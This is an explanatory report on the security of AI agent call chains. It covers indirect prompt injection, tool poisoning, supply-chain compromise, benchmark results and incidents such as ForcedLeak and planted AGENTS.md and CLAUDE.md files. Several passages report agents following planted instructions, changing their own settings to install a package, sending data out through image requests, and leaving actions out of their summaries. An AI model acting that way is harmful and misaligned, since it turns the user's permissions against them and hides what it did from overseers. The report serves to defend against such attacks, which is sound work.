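# Security of AI agent call chains: intent tampering, call-chain poisoning and supply-chain weaknesses

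## How an agent's chain of calls works and whom it trusts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a mailbox, look up a record and move money in response to one request. Each structured request that the agent sends to outside software is a tool call, and the call chain is the ordered series of tool calls, together with any handovers to other agents. Call-chain security concerns what happens when someone other than the user influences one of these steps. Later steps build on the results of earlier ones, so a small corruption near the start can lead to a real action taken in the user's name.

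For example, an accounts clerk might ask an agent to pay the supplier invoices that match an order. The agent reads a supplier's email, parses the attached invoice for the amount and the bank account, and queries the company's order database. If the figures match, it delegates the payment to a second agent, which sends the money. This chain has five links, and the clerk may see only a final confirmation.

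### The agent loop

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reduces the loop to four stages: plan, select a tool, execute, and update state. The clerk's request first enters the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces anything. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the available tools. The model, or a separate planner, uses this context to work out a series of steps. The model then writes a tool call, such as a mailbox search for unread messages with attachments, by giving the tool's name and arguments.

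The model only writes the tool call. An ordinary program around it reads the call, searches the mailbox and appends the emails it finds to the context. The model then reads the whole context again, including the emails, and writes the next call. This repeats until the agent has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue.

An agent's sequence of steps is not fixed in advance. The security vendor CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) contrasts this with traditional software, which follows fixed code paths. A conventional invoice program checks the purchase order because a programmer wrote code to do so. An agent checks it because, given everything in its context, that seems the sensible next step, so different text in the context can lead it to take a different step or skip the check.

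An agent's results also come back to it as inputs, so corruption can spread from one step to later ones. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, describe how a bad input alters the model's reasoning, the resulting decision changes a memory or calls a tool, the tool changes something outside, and the agent later observes that change and reasons from it. Suppose the invoice agent saves a wrong account number to the supplier's record in March. In April it will find that number in the company's own files, where it looks like a fact. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, in *Agent-Fence*, describe a general shift from unsafe text to unsafe trajectories. The clerk wanted the agent to read an email, open an attachment and make a payment, and the problem may lie only in how those actions combine.

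### Servers, skills and sub-agents

Most agents get their tools from elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that standardises how agents discover, describe and call external tools (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools and describes each one in plain language. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool suits the current step. Unlike documentation for a human programmer, the descriptions are therefore part of the text that steers the agent. Whoever runs the server writes them, so attackers can hide instructions there, a technique known as tool poisoning.

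A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent how to do a task. For the invoice agent, it might specify which fields to compare when matching, how large a difference to tolerate, and when to stop and ask. The agent is supposed to follow the skill, so the skill's author influences everything the agent does with it.

Delegation adds more agents. IBM's *什么是 AI 智能体安全？*, an introduction to agent security, describes an arrangement in which a central planning agent manages the workflow and assigns parts of it to executing agents. Here the clerk's agent is the planner and the payment agent executes. The split is sensible because only the payment agent then needs access to the bank. But in the simplest version of this design, the payment agent sees only the message that the clerk's agent sends it. It can't check that message against the email,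 the invoice or the clerk's request, because it has never seen them.

### Instructions and data in one context

A language model receives the system prompt, the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the body of a stranger's email as one sequence of text. A database program, by contrast, can send a command and its values through separate channels, so that a customer surname that looks like a command isn't run as one. Developers label the parts of the model's input and train models to give some parts priority over others. But the labels are in the same sequence of text, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. No mechanism enforces the priority the way an operating system stops one user from opening another's files.

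Indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In a direct attack, a user types the hostile instructions into the system, whereas an indirect attacker needs no account on it and may never interact with it. In the invoice example, the supplier's email could contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to treat the order check as already complete. In Dehghantanha's assessment, cleaning the input, separating roles and fencing off outside content all help but are not yet reliable, and the operator has to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

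In a chatbot, the damage from such an instruction is mostly a bad answer. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026), an authorised test of 14,560 runs on one agent system, notes that once an agent can read pages, parse documents, call tools and load skills, injection can affect the agent's actions as well. The lab also found no single entry point to defend. The risk varied with the wording of the attack, the kind of content that carried it, how a file represented its text, the skills in use and the permissions on the tools.

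Even a clean separation between instructions and data would not fully solve the problem. A forged invoice with the attacker's bank account on it contains no instructions, but an agent that never obeyed outside content could still accept the account number as genuine and pay. Injection is the best-known way to misuse an agent, but false data can have a similar effect wherever the agent has no independent source to check it against.

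### The agent as a confused deputy

Either trick is useful to an attacker because the agent acts with its user's permissions. The payment agent can log in to the company's bank, which the person who sent the email cannot do. In computer security, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy, a term older than AI agents.

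In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, written for the security vendor Trend Micro, Park calls the pattern in agents "return-to-tool", in which embedded instructions cause the agent to call tools it already has authority to use. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox Security, another vendor, gave much the same account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*: "The agent already has the permissions it needs." Both firms sell protection against such attacks, but this claim follows from how agents work, not from incident counts. The attack involves no password cracking and may involve no malicious code. If an agent is tricked into making a payment, the bank receives it from the right customer with valid credentials. Access control can confirm that the agent is allowed to pay, but it cannot confirm who wanted the payment made.

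Loose permissions add to the risk. An agent often has more access than its task requires, and IBM warns that attackers can exploit permissions left in place after they are no longer needed. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a conference talk from NVIDIA's AI red team (a group that attacks its own side's systems to find flaws), Lynch and Harang (2025) conclude that builders should choose an agent's tools knowing that attackers can potentially control the model that drives it.

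### Who controls each link of the invoice chain

Here, an agent "trusts" an input when it acts on that input without a further check, even if nobody decided that the input deserves trust. The table lists what the agents read at each link in the chain and who can shape it.

| Link | What the agent reads | Who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | Sender's name, subject, message body | Anyone who can send mail to the address, including someone who has taken over a real supplier's account |
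| Parsing the invoice | Text and figures extracted from the attachment | Whoever made the file; also the maker of the parsing tool, whose output the agent reads in place of the file |
| Querying the order database | The order record | Purchasing staff and anyone else who can edit the record; the operator of the server that connects the database. The search term itself comes from the invoice |
| Delegating to the payment agent | The handover message | The first agent writes it, so everyone above has some influence |
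| Paying | Payee, amount and reference; the payment tool's description and replies | Everyone who shaped the handover message; the provider of the payment tool |

The attackers in that last column match the classes in Dehghantanha's threat model fairly well. A malicious content provider writes the email or the invoice. An attacker who has compromised an outside service sends mail from the supplier's genuine account, which defeats any check on the sender's address. A supply-chain attacker compromises the parser or the payment tool before the company installs it, and an insider can edit the order record. Dehghantanha also includes the ordinary outsider who sends prompts to the agent as any user would, though an internal accounts agent gives that person little opportunity to attack.

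Only the order record originates inside the company; everything else the agents read about a payment comes from outside. Matching the invoice against the order is therefore the only substantial check in the chain, and it is partial. An order records goods and a price, but if it does not also record the supplier's bank account, an invoice with the correct amount and the wrong account passes. The agent also finds the order by the number printed on the invoice, so whoever wrote the invoice chooses which record the agent consults.

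When one agent hands a task to another, the input looks internal even if it came from outside. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports demonstrations by an independent security specialist, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, in which one agent took in a planted instruction and passed it to the next as an ordinary task. The receiving agent trusted the internal sender and carried out a command that the system might have rejected if the attacker had sent it directly. In the invoice chain, text from a stranger's email reaches the payment agent as a request from accounts.

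The user may not notice an attack. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance scenario in which someone alters a tool's description and the agent then sends invoice data to an outsider as part of a routine supplier query. The analyst who made the request gets an answer that shows no sign of the leak.

Research covers these links unevenly. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 experimental studies whose code, data or attack prompts are public, and found that most of the evidence came from single agents, with much less on complex systems of several agents. They caution that this describes their selection and may not hold for the whole field. Still, it suggests we can be more confident about what happens when an agent reads the email than when it hands work to another agent.

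### Intent tampering, call-chain poisoning and supply-chain compromise

Intent tampering means causing an agent to pursue a goal, or take an action, other than the one its user authorised. The term names an effect, such as when the clerk authorised payment of matching invoices to suppliers and the agent paid a thief, or paid without matching the invoices. The definition includes actions as well as goals because an agent can pursue exactly the task it received and still take the wrong action if it is misled about one account number. IBM draws a similar line between manipulating an agent's goals and hijacking it into an unintended action.

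Call-chain poisoning means corrupting one link of a call chain so that later links accept the corruption and act on it. One way to introduce the corruption is supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker tampers with a component used to build the agent system or exploits a weakness in one. The agentic supply chain includes models, frameworks, servers, skills, plugins, packages and the registries that distribute them.

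Intent tampering, call-chain poisoning and a supply-chain weakness can all occur in one theft. A rigged parser replaces the account number on every invoice it reads. The first agent copies the false number into its handover message, and the payment agent accepts it and sends the money to the wrong account. The three can also occur separately. A hostile email that persuades the agent to skip the order check tampers with the clerk's intent, even though every component is genuine. A malicious skill may steal passwords from the machine it is installed on without affecting the agent's work. A false account number may pass through three links before a person at the last one spots it, in which case the chain was poisoned but the clerk's intent was not overridden.

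These are working definitions because usage is unsettled. A search in English and Chinese (意图篡改 for intent tampering, 调用链投毒 for call-chain poisoning) found no authoritative definition of either term. Chinese official writing on agents divides the subject differently. The policy document that China's internet regulator and other departments issued in May 2026 defines agents by their capacity for autonomous "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation that Sinocism edited. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, the document sorts agents' risks into those internal to the agent, those from the supply chain and those that arise in use. A grading guide from the news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology follows the agent's loop from input through memory and tools to collaboration.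 In *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, 曹 and 向 (2026) introduce the guide with a list of risks that includes prompt injection, permission hijacking and loss of control among cooperating agents.

The nearest equivalents come from Microsoft's 2026 list of ways agents fail, summarised in *微软确定了人工智能代理被入侵的七种新方式* (卢, 2026). "Goal hijacking" covers instructions that appear to agree with the legitimate task but quietly redirect it. "Session context contamination" covers planted data that influences later reasoning without setting off a security control at any single step, which is close to call-chain poisoning inside one agent. The list also has a separate entry for agentic supply-chain compromise, where Microsoft stresses that natural language can cause harm without malicious code.

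Other groups have coined their own names. CrowdStrike uses the term "agentic tool chain attacks". FINOS's risk framework for the financial sector has an entry called *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, which covers malicious input that leads an agent to pick the wrong tool, run a dangerous sequence of calls or put a bad parameter into a legitimate call, such as the thief's account number in a normal payment. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) study how tools in a shared pool can interfere with one another, a threat they call "cross-tool harvesting and polluting". These terms overlap heavily, but no two cover exactly the same attacks.

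A separate term for an attack's spread between agents is useful because defenders can stop the spread at points other than the initial entry. Mohiuddin called his agent-to-agent attacks "protocol pivoting", and Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec replied, iXBT reports, that they are essentially a form of prompt injection. Vervier seems right about how the attack gets in. But a better filter on incoming email does not stop a payment agent from accepting whatever the first agent sends, and that weakness would remain even if the false data came from a faulty parser rather than an injection.

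### The OWASP categories

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list ten categories, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, each with a short description and most with a real incident. They don't use the terms "intent tampering" or "call-chain poisoning", so the right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions.

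| OWASP category | How it could appear in the invoice chain | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A hidden line in the email gives the agent a different task | Intent tampering |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses the genuine payment tool to pay the wrong party | Intent tampering |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent's bank access serves someone who has none | The confused deputy, which gives tampering its reach |
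| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A rigged parser alters account numbers | Supply-chain compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An attachment leads the agent to run the attacker's code | No single equivalent; a possible result of all three |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false account number stays in the supplier's record | Call-chain poisoning that lasts beyond one request |
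| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message reaches the payment agent | Call-chain poisoning at the handover |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong figure spreads through a whole payment run | Call-chain poisoning, if an attacker started it |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a manager to approve | Intent tampering by way of the person who approves |
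| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its task with no attacker involved | Outside all three |

A single attack can belong in several rows. Mondaq's paraphrase of the list gives a similar case, in which a finance assistant, misled by a forged invoice, recommends an urgent payment, and a manager who trusts its explanation approves the transfer. The example is listed under ASI09, but it also involves a corrupted input and an outcome that nobody in the company wanted. Baek and colleagues allow for this overlap by giving each threat multiple labels, but their labels don't record the order of events, which is central to call-chain poisoning. Dehghantanha comes closer to capturing this order by dividing attackers' goals into enablers, such as supply-chain compromise, and outcomes, such as fraud.

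ASI08 is the loosest fit. Poisoning implies an attacker, but by Mondaq's explanation of the OWASP category, a cascade can also begin with an agent's own error or hallucination. The distinction makes no difference to the payment agent, which receives the same message whether a bad scan or a thief misplaced the decimal point.

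## Intent tampering: how a request is changed before it is carried out

The clerk asked the agent to pay the supplier invoices that match an order. An attacker who controls something the agent reads can change that request by replacing the goal, adding a step, altering a parameter or distorting the facts the agent uses to decide. These changes differ mainly in how much of the clerk's task the agent still carries out, and so in how likely the clerk is to notice.

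Replacing the goal is the crudest form of intent tampering. The attacker puts a line in the supplier's email instructing the agent to drop the invoices and forward the month's correspondence to an outside address, and the agent complies. When the suppliers aren't paid, someone complains and the company investigates. If the attacker adds a step instead, the agent pays every invoice correctly but also forwards the correspondence, and the clerk sees the usual confirmation.

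An attacker who alters a parameter leaves the task and the list of steps unchanged. The agent makes one payment, through the proper tool and for the right amount, but to the thief's account. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, separates attacks that trigger a tool the user never asked for from attacks that put the attacker's values into a legitimate call. A control that checks only which tools the agent calls can stop the forwarded mail but not the payment, because the payment uses the proper tool.

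An attacker can distort the facts without planting a command, as the forged invoice showed, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing. The distortion can also be subtler than a false account number. Suppose the clerk also asks the agent which of two disputed invoices deserves payment, and one supplier has padded its attachment with assurances that every other customer pays immediately. The agent has to read the attachment to decide, and those assurances may sway its decision. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and favours one because its text claims that leading experts admire it.

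The four kinds can overlap. A forged invoice distorts a fact (where the supplier banks) and so alters a parameter, the account to be paid. An injected line telling the agent to use a new account alters the same parameter with a direct instruction.

### Intent-to-Execution Integrity

In a May 2026 position paper, Qu and colleagues try to define what an agent would have to guarantee to rule all of this out. They start by comparing an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes, and CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a mathematical proof of this. An agent also translates in stages, from a request to a plan, then to tool calls, then to changes in files and accounts. If the final changes still reflect what the user meant, the agent has what they call intent-to-execution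 integrity.

They trace violations to the untrusted data an agent reads and the untrusted tools it runs, and derive four properties that must all hold. For the invoice chain, these properties are as follows.

| Property | What it requires | A violation in the invoice chain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user, or to content the user told the agent to follow | The agent forwards correspondence because an email told it to |
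| Data Flow Integrity | Values in tool calls obey rules about where they came from and where they may go | Another supplier's confidential prices end up in an outgoing reply |
| Judgment Integrity | Material that has no bearing on the right answer does not change the agent's decision | Boasting in an attachment settles a disputed invoice |
| Tool Integrity | A tool does what it declares and nothing else | The invoice parser also copies each file to an outside server |

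Judgment Integrity has a formula. Let q be the user's query, d the outside material the agent must read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. Someone then adds content δ that leaves the correct answer unchanged, such as self-praise in a paper under review. The property requires that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ. In other words, the review score must be the same with the self-praise as without it.

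Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties suffice because each blocks one of the four possible routes of attack. At any moment an agent is reasoning, constructing a tool call or executing one. Biased material can corrupt the reasoning, a planted instruction can corrupt the choice of call, a value from the wrong source can corrupt the call's arguments, and a deceptive tool can corrupt the execution.

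The forged invoice is a hard case for this scheme. Instruction Integrity holds, because the clerk did ask for the payment, and every tool behaves as declared. Judgment Integrity is little help, since the false account number is evidence the agent needs, and a careful person with only that invoice would have paid the same account. That leaves Data Flow Integrity, which the payment violates only if the company already has a rule that account numbers must come from its own supplier register. Qu and colleagues concede that writing such rules by hand for every tool becomes impractical once there are many third-party skills.

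They also checked eleven existing defences against the properties and found none that covers all four. CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, fully enforces two of them. They answer the objection that the standard is too strong for practical systems by noting that formal verification also defines correctness for whole programs, even though its techniques struggle with large ones. This is a reasonable defence of an ideal, but the comparison with a compiler has a separate weakness.

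### What the user authorised

A C program has a defined meaning, so one can ask whether the compiled version preserves it. But the request "Pay the invoices that match" does not specify how close a match must be, or what to do when a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment, so there is no original meaning on those points for the agent to preserve.

Attackers can exploit this gap. Ma and colleagues sorted the user requests in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of agent tests, by how much they leave open. Some name the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one the user types out. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying a bill whose payee and amount are in a file. The loosest leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With no defence in place, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded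 against GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time with the loosest requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. Both are small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the same attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, so the differences between kinds of request are more informative than the success rates themselves.

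The gap seems to arise because, when the user has told the agent to do whatever a list contains, a planted item looks like part of the job, and comparing it with the request won't expose it. Qu and colleagues allow for this kind of delegation. When a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, they count the recipe's steps as authorised "within the delegated scope", but users often leave that scope vague.

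An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in outside content. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes test tasks in which the agent must follow at least one such instruction to finish what the user asked for. An everyday example is an invoice that asks for a reference number on the transfer.

Researchers also disagree about whose intent counts. For Qu and colleagues, authority comes from the authenticated user. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) trusts the organisation's policies, the agent's role and its developer's design, but not the user's request. An agent that obeys a dishonest clerk's instruction to pay a cousin follows the trusted intent on the first view but violates it on the second. Tests seldom settle the disagreement because agent benchmarks score task success and often leave role permission, approval and provenance implicit, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026)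 observes.

A workable definition of authorised intent would include what the request states, the standing rules the user works under, and any further choice the user would accept if they knew where it came from. No program can fully check the last part, because it depends on what a person would have said. Even so, the definition sensibly excludes the account number in the invoice example, because the clerk relied on the document for the number but would not have agreed to one that a stranger put there.

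### Tampering and honest mistakes

An agent can also pay the wrong account by accident, because it misread a blurred digit or confused two suppliers with similar names. In intent tampering, an attacker deliberately causes the error. Qu and colleagues define security violations as cases where execution departs from the user's intent "due to attacks".

The comparison with compilers is also less exact than it appears. The proof for CompCert covers the compiler's own errors and does not consider an attacker. Qu and colleagues' four properties describe resistance to manipulation rather than general correctness, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still misread an invoice.

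Agents often fail at tasks without being attacked, so tests have to distinguish ordinary errors from tampering. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of the users' tasks with no injection or defence in place. Counting every wrong result as a successful attack would therefore badly inflate the attack success rate. The usual solution is to give the attacker a specific goal, such as a transfer to a named account, and count only the runs that achieve it. In a real incident the attacker's goal isn't known beforehand, so an investigator has to find out where the wrong value came from. Repeated misdirected payments to the same account also suggest an attack, because misread digits would send money more or less at random.

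### How often agents follow planted instructions

*AgentDojo* set the pattern for measuring intent tampering. The 2024 version had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, each combining an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark as simulating four settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat) with over 900 such pairings. The attack text is placed where outside data would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether money was transferred or a message was sent. The benchmark's standard attack uses fixed text, so a model that resists it may still follow a different attack.

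Tencent Zhuque Lab tested a much wider range of attacks in August 2026. Its target was DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent system then in developer preview, running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash with no extra protection switched on. The lab delivered each of 35 attack goals through 16 kinds of content, in both plain-text and file-based versions, which made 1,120 cases. It ran each case with 13 wordings of the attack, for a total of 14,560 runs. Simulated tools recorded any emails, transfers or commands the agent attempted, so nothing reached the outside world. Fixed rules scored each run, and a language model separately judged the full record of the agent's actions.

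The attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs by Tencent Zhuque Lab's rules and in 5.3% by the language model's count. Success varied widely by goal. Three of the 35 goals only required the model to produce specific text, and by the language model's count these succeeded 35.7% of the time. The other 32 required a sensitive tool call with the right parameters and succeeded 2.5% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for someone worried about payments. Based on these rates, the three text-only goals account for more than half of all full successes.

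The carrier mattered too. The table gives the rule-based success rates for some of the content types.

| Carrier | As plain text | Through a file |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skill | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |

The parser that extracts a file's text may drop a field, keep a hidden one or run two together, so the model may receive something different from what a person sees. The effect does not always go in the same direction, as the chat messages show. A company that tests its invoice agent by pasting text into a prompt has therefore not tested what happens when the agent opens a PDF.

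Wording made a similar difference. In plain text, attacks that stated their goal directly succeeded 5.7% of the time, and attacks that presented the goal as the last step of a task already under way succeeded 17.0% of the time, as judged by the language model. In one such run, the agent was asked to summarise quarterly updates from a web page. The page described extra work as a follow-up, and the agent then issued file commands in a test directory. In another run, scattered fields inside a skill for summarising PDFs combined into an instruction to send out a contact list, and the agent called the simulated email tool. In both runs, the attack added a step to an ordinary task. The results come from one model in one configuration, and the lab was also previewing its own testing product.

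*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and with government institutes from Britain and the United States. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a fake marketing email led an agent checking a mailbox for urgent messages to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

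Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which were taken from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. They treat the rates as an upper bound for a single-turn attack because participants could read the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, whereas a stranger emailing an invoice agent would have to guess both.

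A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses an earlier contest in which about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced over 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4%. With a selected subset of those attacks, a single query produced violations in 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, and ten queries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models.

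Rates were far higher in other tests. *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes research in which testers added a malicious step to 500 README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. Agents carried out the step about 84% of the time when it was worded as a direct command, and less often when it was worded as a suggestion. When the step was two links away from the main file, the rate was about 91%. An agent setting up software is supposed to follow the README, so this is the loosest kind of request in Ma and colleagues' classification. Fifteen people who reviewed the files failed to identify the planted step.

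*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ in where hostile content enters and what a successful injection leads to. We can therefore learn little about which agent is safer by comparing 84% with 2.5%. Comparisons within one study, where only the wording or the file type changes, are much more reliable.

### ForcedLeak: instructions in a customer record

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma Security found the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and reported it on 28 July 2025. It affected organisations that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves submissions from a form on a company's public website as sales records in its customer database. Anyone who filled in the form could therefore write text that the company's agent might later read.

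Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's Description field, which holds about 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The text stayed in the customer record until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, as Information Security Buzz describes. The agent then read the record, followed the instructions and gathered other customer data. The employee's question was legitimate, but the attack added a step to how the agent answered it.

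The data then left through an image request. When software loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, so whoever runs that server can read any data included in the address. Salesforce had a list of approved domains to prevent this, but one domain on it had expired. The researchers registered it for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, attributes the leak to a combination of poor checks on what entered the agent's context, an overly permissive model, and the gap in the domain policy.

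Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and limited the agents to trusted addresses. A company spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted URLs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest part of such an attack to remove. The patches would not by themselves stop an agent from obeying text in a sales record, though, and an attacker who wants to change a record inside the company does not need to send data out.

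### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Coding agents look for a text file of standing instructions in the folder where they work. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain how to build or test a project, and the agent treats them as guidance from the people it works for.

On 22 October 2026 the firm Forever Security published "Markdown Is the New Executable", according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Forever's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. An AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines, contained the instruction to install it. Nobody knew how the file got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports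 that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. Websites can save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems ask before running a downloaded program, but they show no warning for a text file.

The researchers then tried the file on Codex. By their count, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task they gave it in that folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) adds that most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package, and that the researchers ran the real one once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

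The researchers built the Claude Code attack themselves. They wrote a CLAUDE.md file that presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. The change actually sent the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. With that token, they could take over the account. Claude Code often refuses suspicious changes of this kind, but it made this one about half the time. This result shows what would be possible, while the evidence from a real machine concerns one file aimed at Codex.

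Forever sells software that monitors agents, and Help Net Security does not give the number of trials behind either percentage. The firm's own customer data suggest that running a coding agent in the Downloads folder is common. About half of its customers do so, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Clubic also reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration in which a web page saved a harmless file. This supports the delivery method but does not show how often agents obey.

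An earlier demonstration needed more access. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team used a malicious software library to write an AGENTS.md file during setup. Codex then inserted a five-minute delay into the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little risk beyond that of a compromised library, which is fair, since such a library can already run code. That objection is weaker in the Downloads case because the attacker may need only a web page.

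Forever's researchers say of their finding that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But that design relies on the file's writer speaking for the user. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, and Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. The user's past work in a folder doesn't establish who wrote the file, and because any website can write to Downloads, the writer could easily be someone who doesn't speak for the user.

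## Tool descriptions that mislead the agent

The text that comes with an agent's tools is harder to inspect than an AGENTS.md file, which a developer can open and read. The software passes the tool text to the model and often shows the user little more than the tool's name. If an accounts department adds a third-party currency converter to its invoice agent, the clerk might see only the name "convert currency", while the model receives everything the converter's author wrote about it.

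### From the server's list to the model's context

An application that uses MCP contains a client that connects to each server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a parameter schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts and can describe each of them in words. The client adds the whole list to the model's context before the clerk makes a request. When a request arrives, the model picks a tool and uses the schema to fill in the arguments.

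The protocol does not limit a description's length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, traced descriptions through the code of eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents) and found that all of them passed the text to the model unchecked. Attackers can also hide instructions in other parts of a tool's specification. According to Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, every component of the specification can influence the agent.

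Unlike a function in an ordinary program, a tool can affect an agent's behavior without being called, because the model has to read the tool's description to decide whether to call it. A currency converter's description, for example, stays in the context alongside those of the email and payment tools. If it contains an instruction about payments, the model can follow that instruction while making a payment, even if it never calls the converter.

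An instruction in a tool description needs different wording from one in a web page. For *MCPTox*, a benchmark for these attacks, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took texts that other researchers had written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues argue that a bare command in a description gives the model no occasion to act on it. Their own texts named an event, such as the next file operation, and gave a technical-sounding reason.

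### Tool poisoning

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents. The attacker controls a server the user has connected, and so writes its tools' descriptions and schemas.

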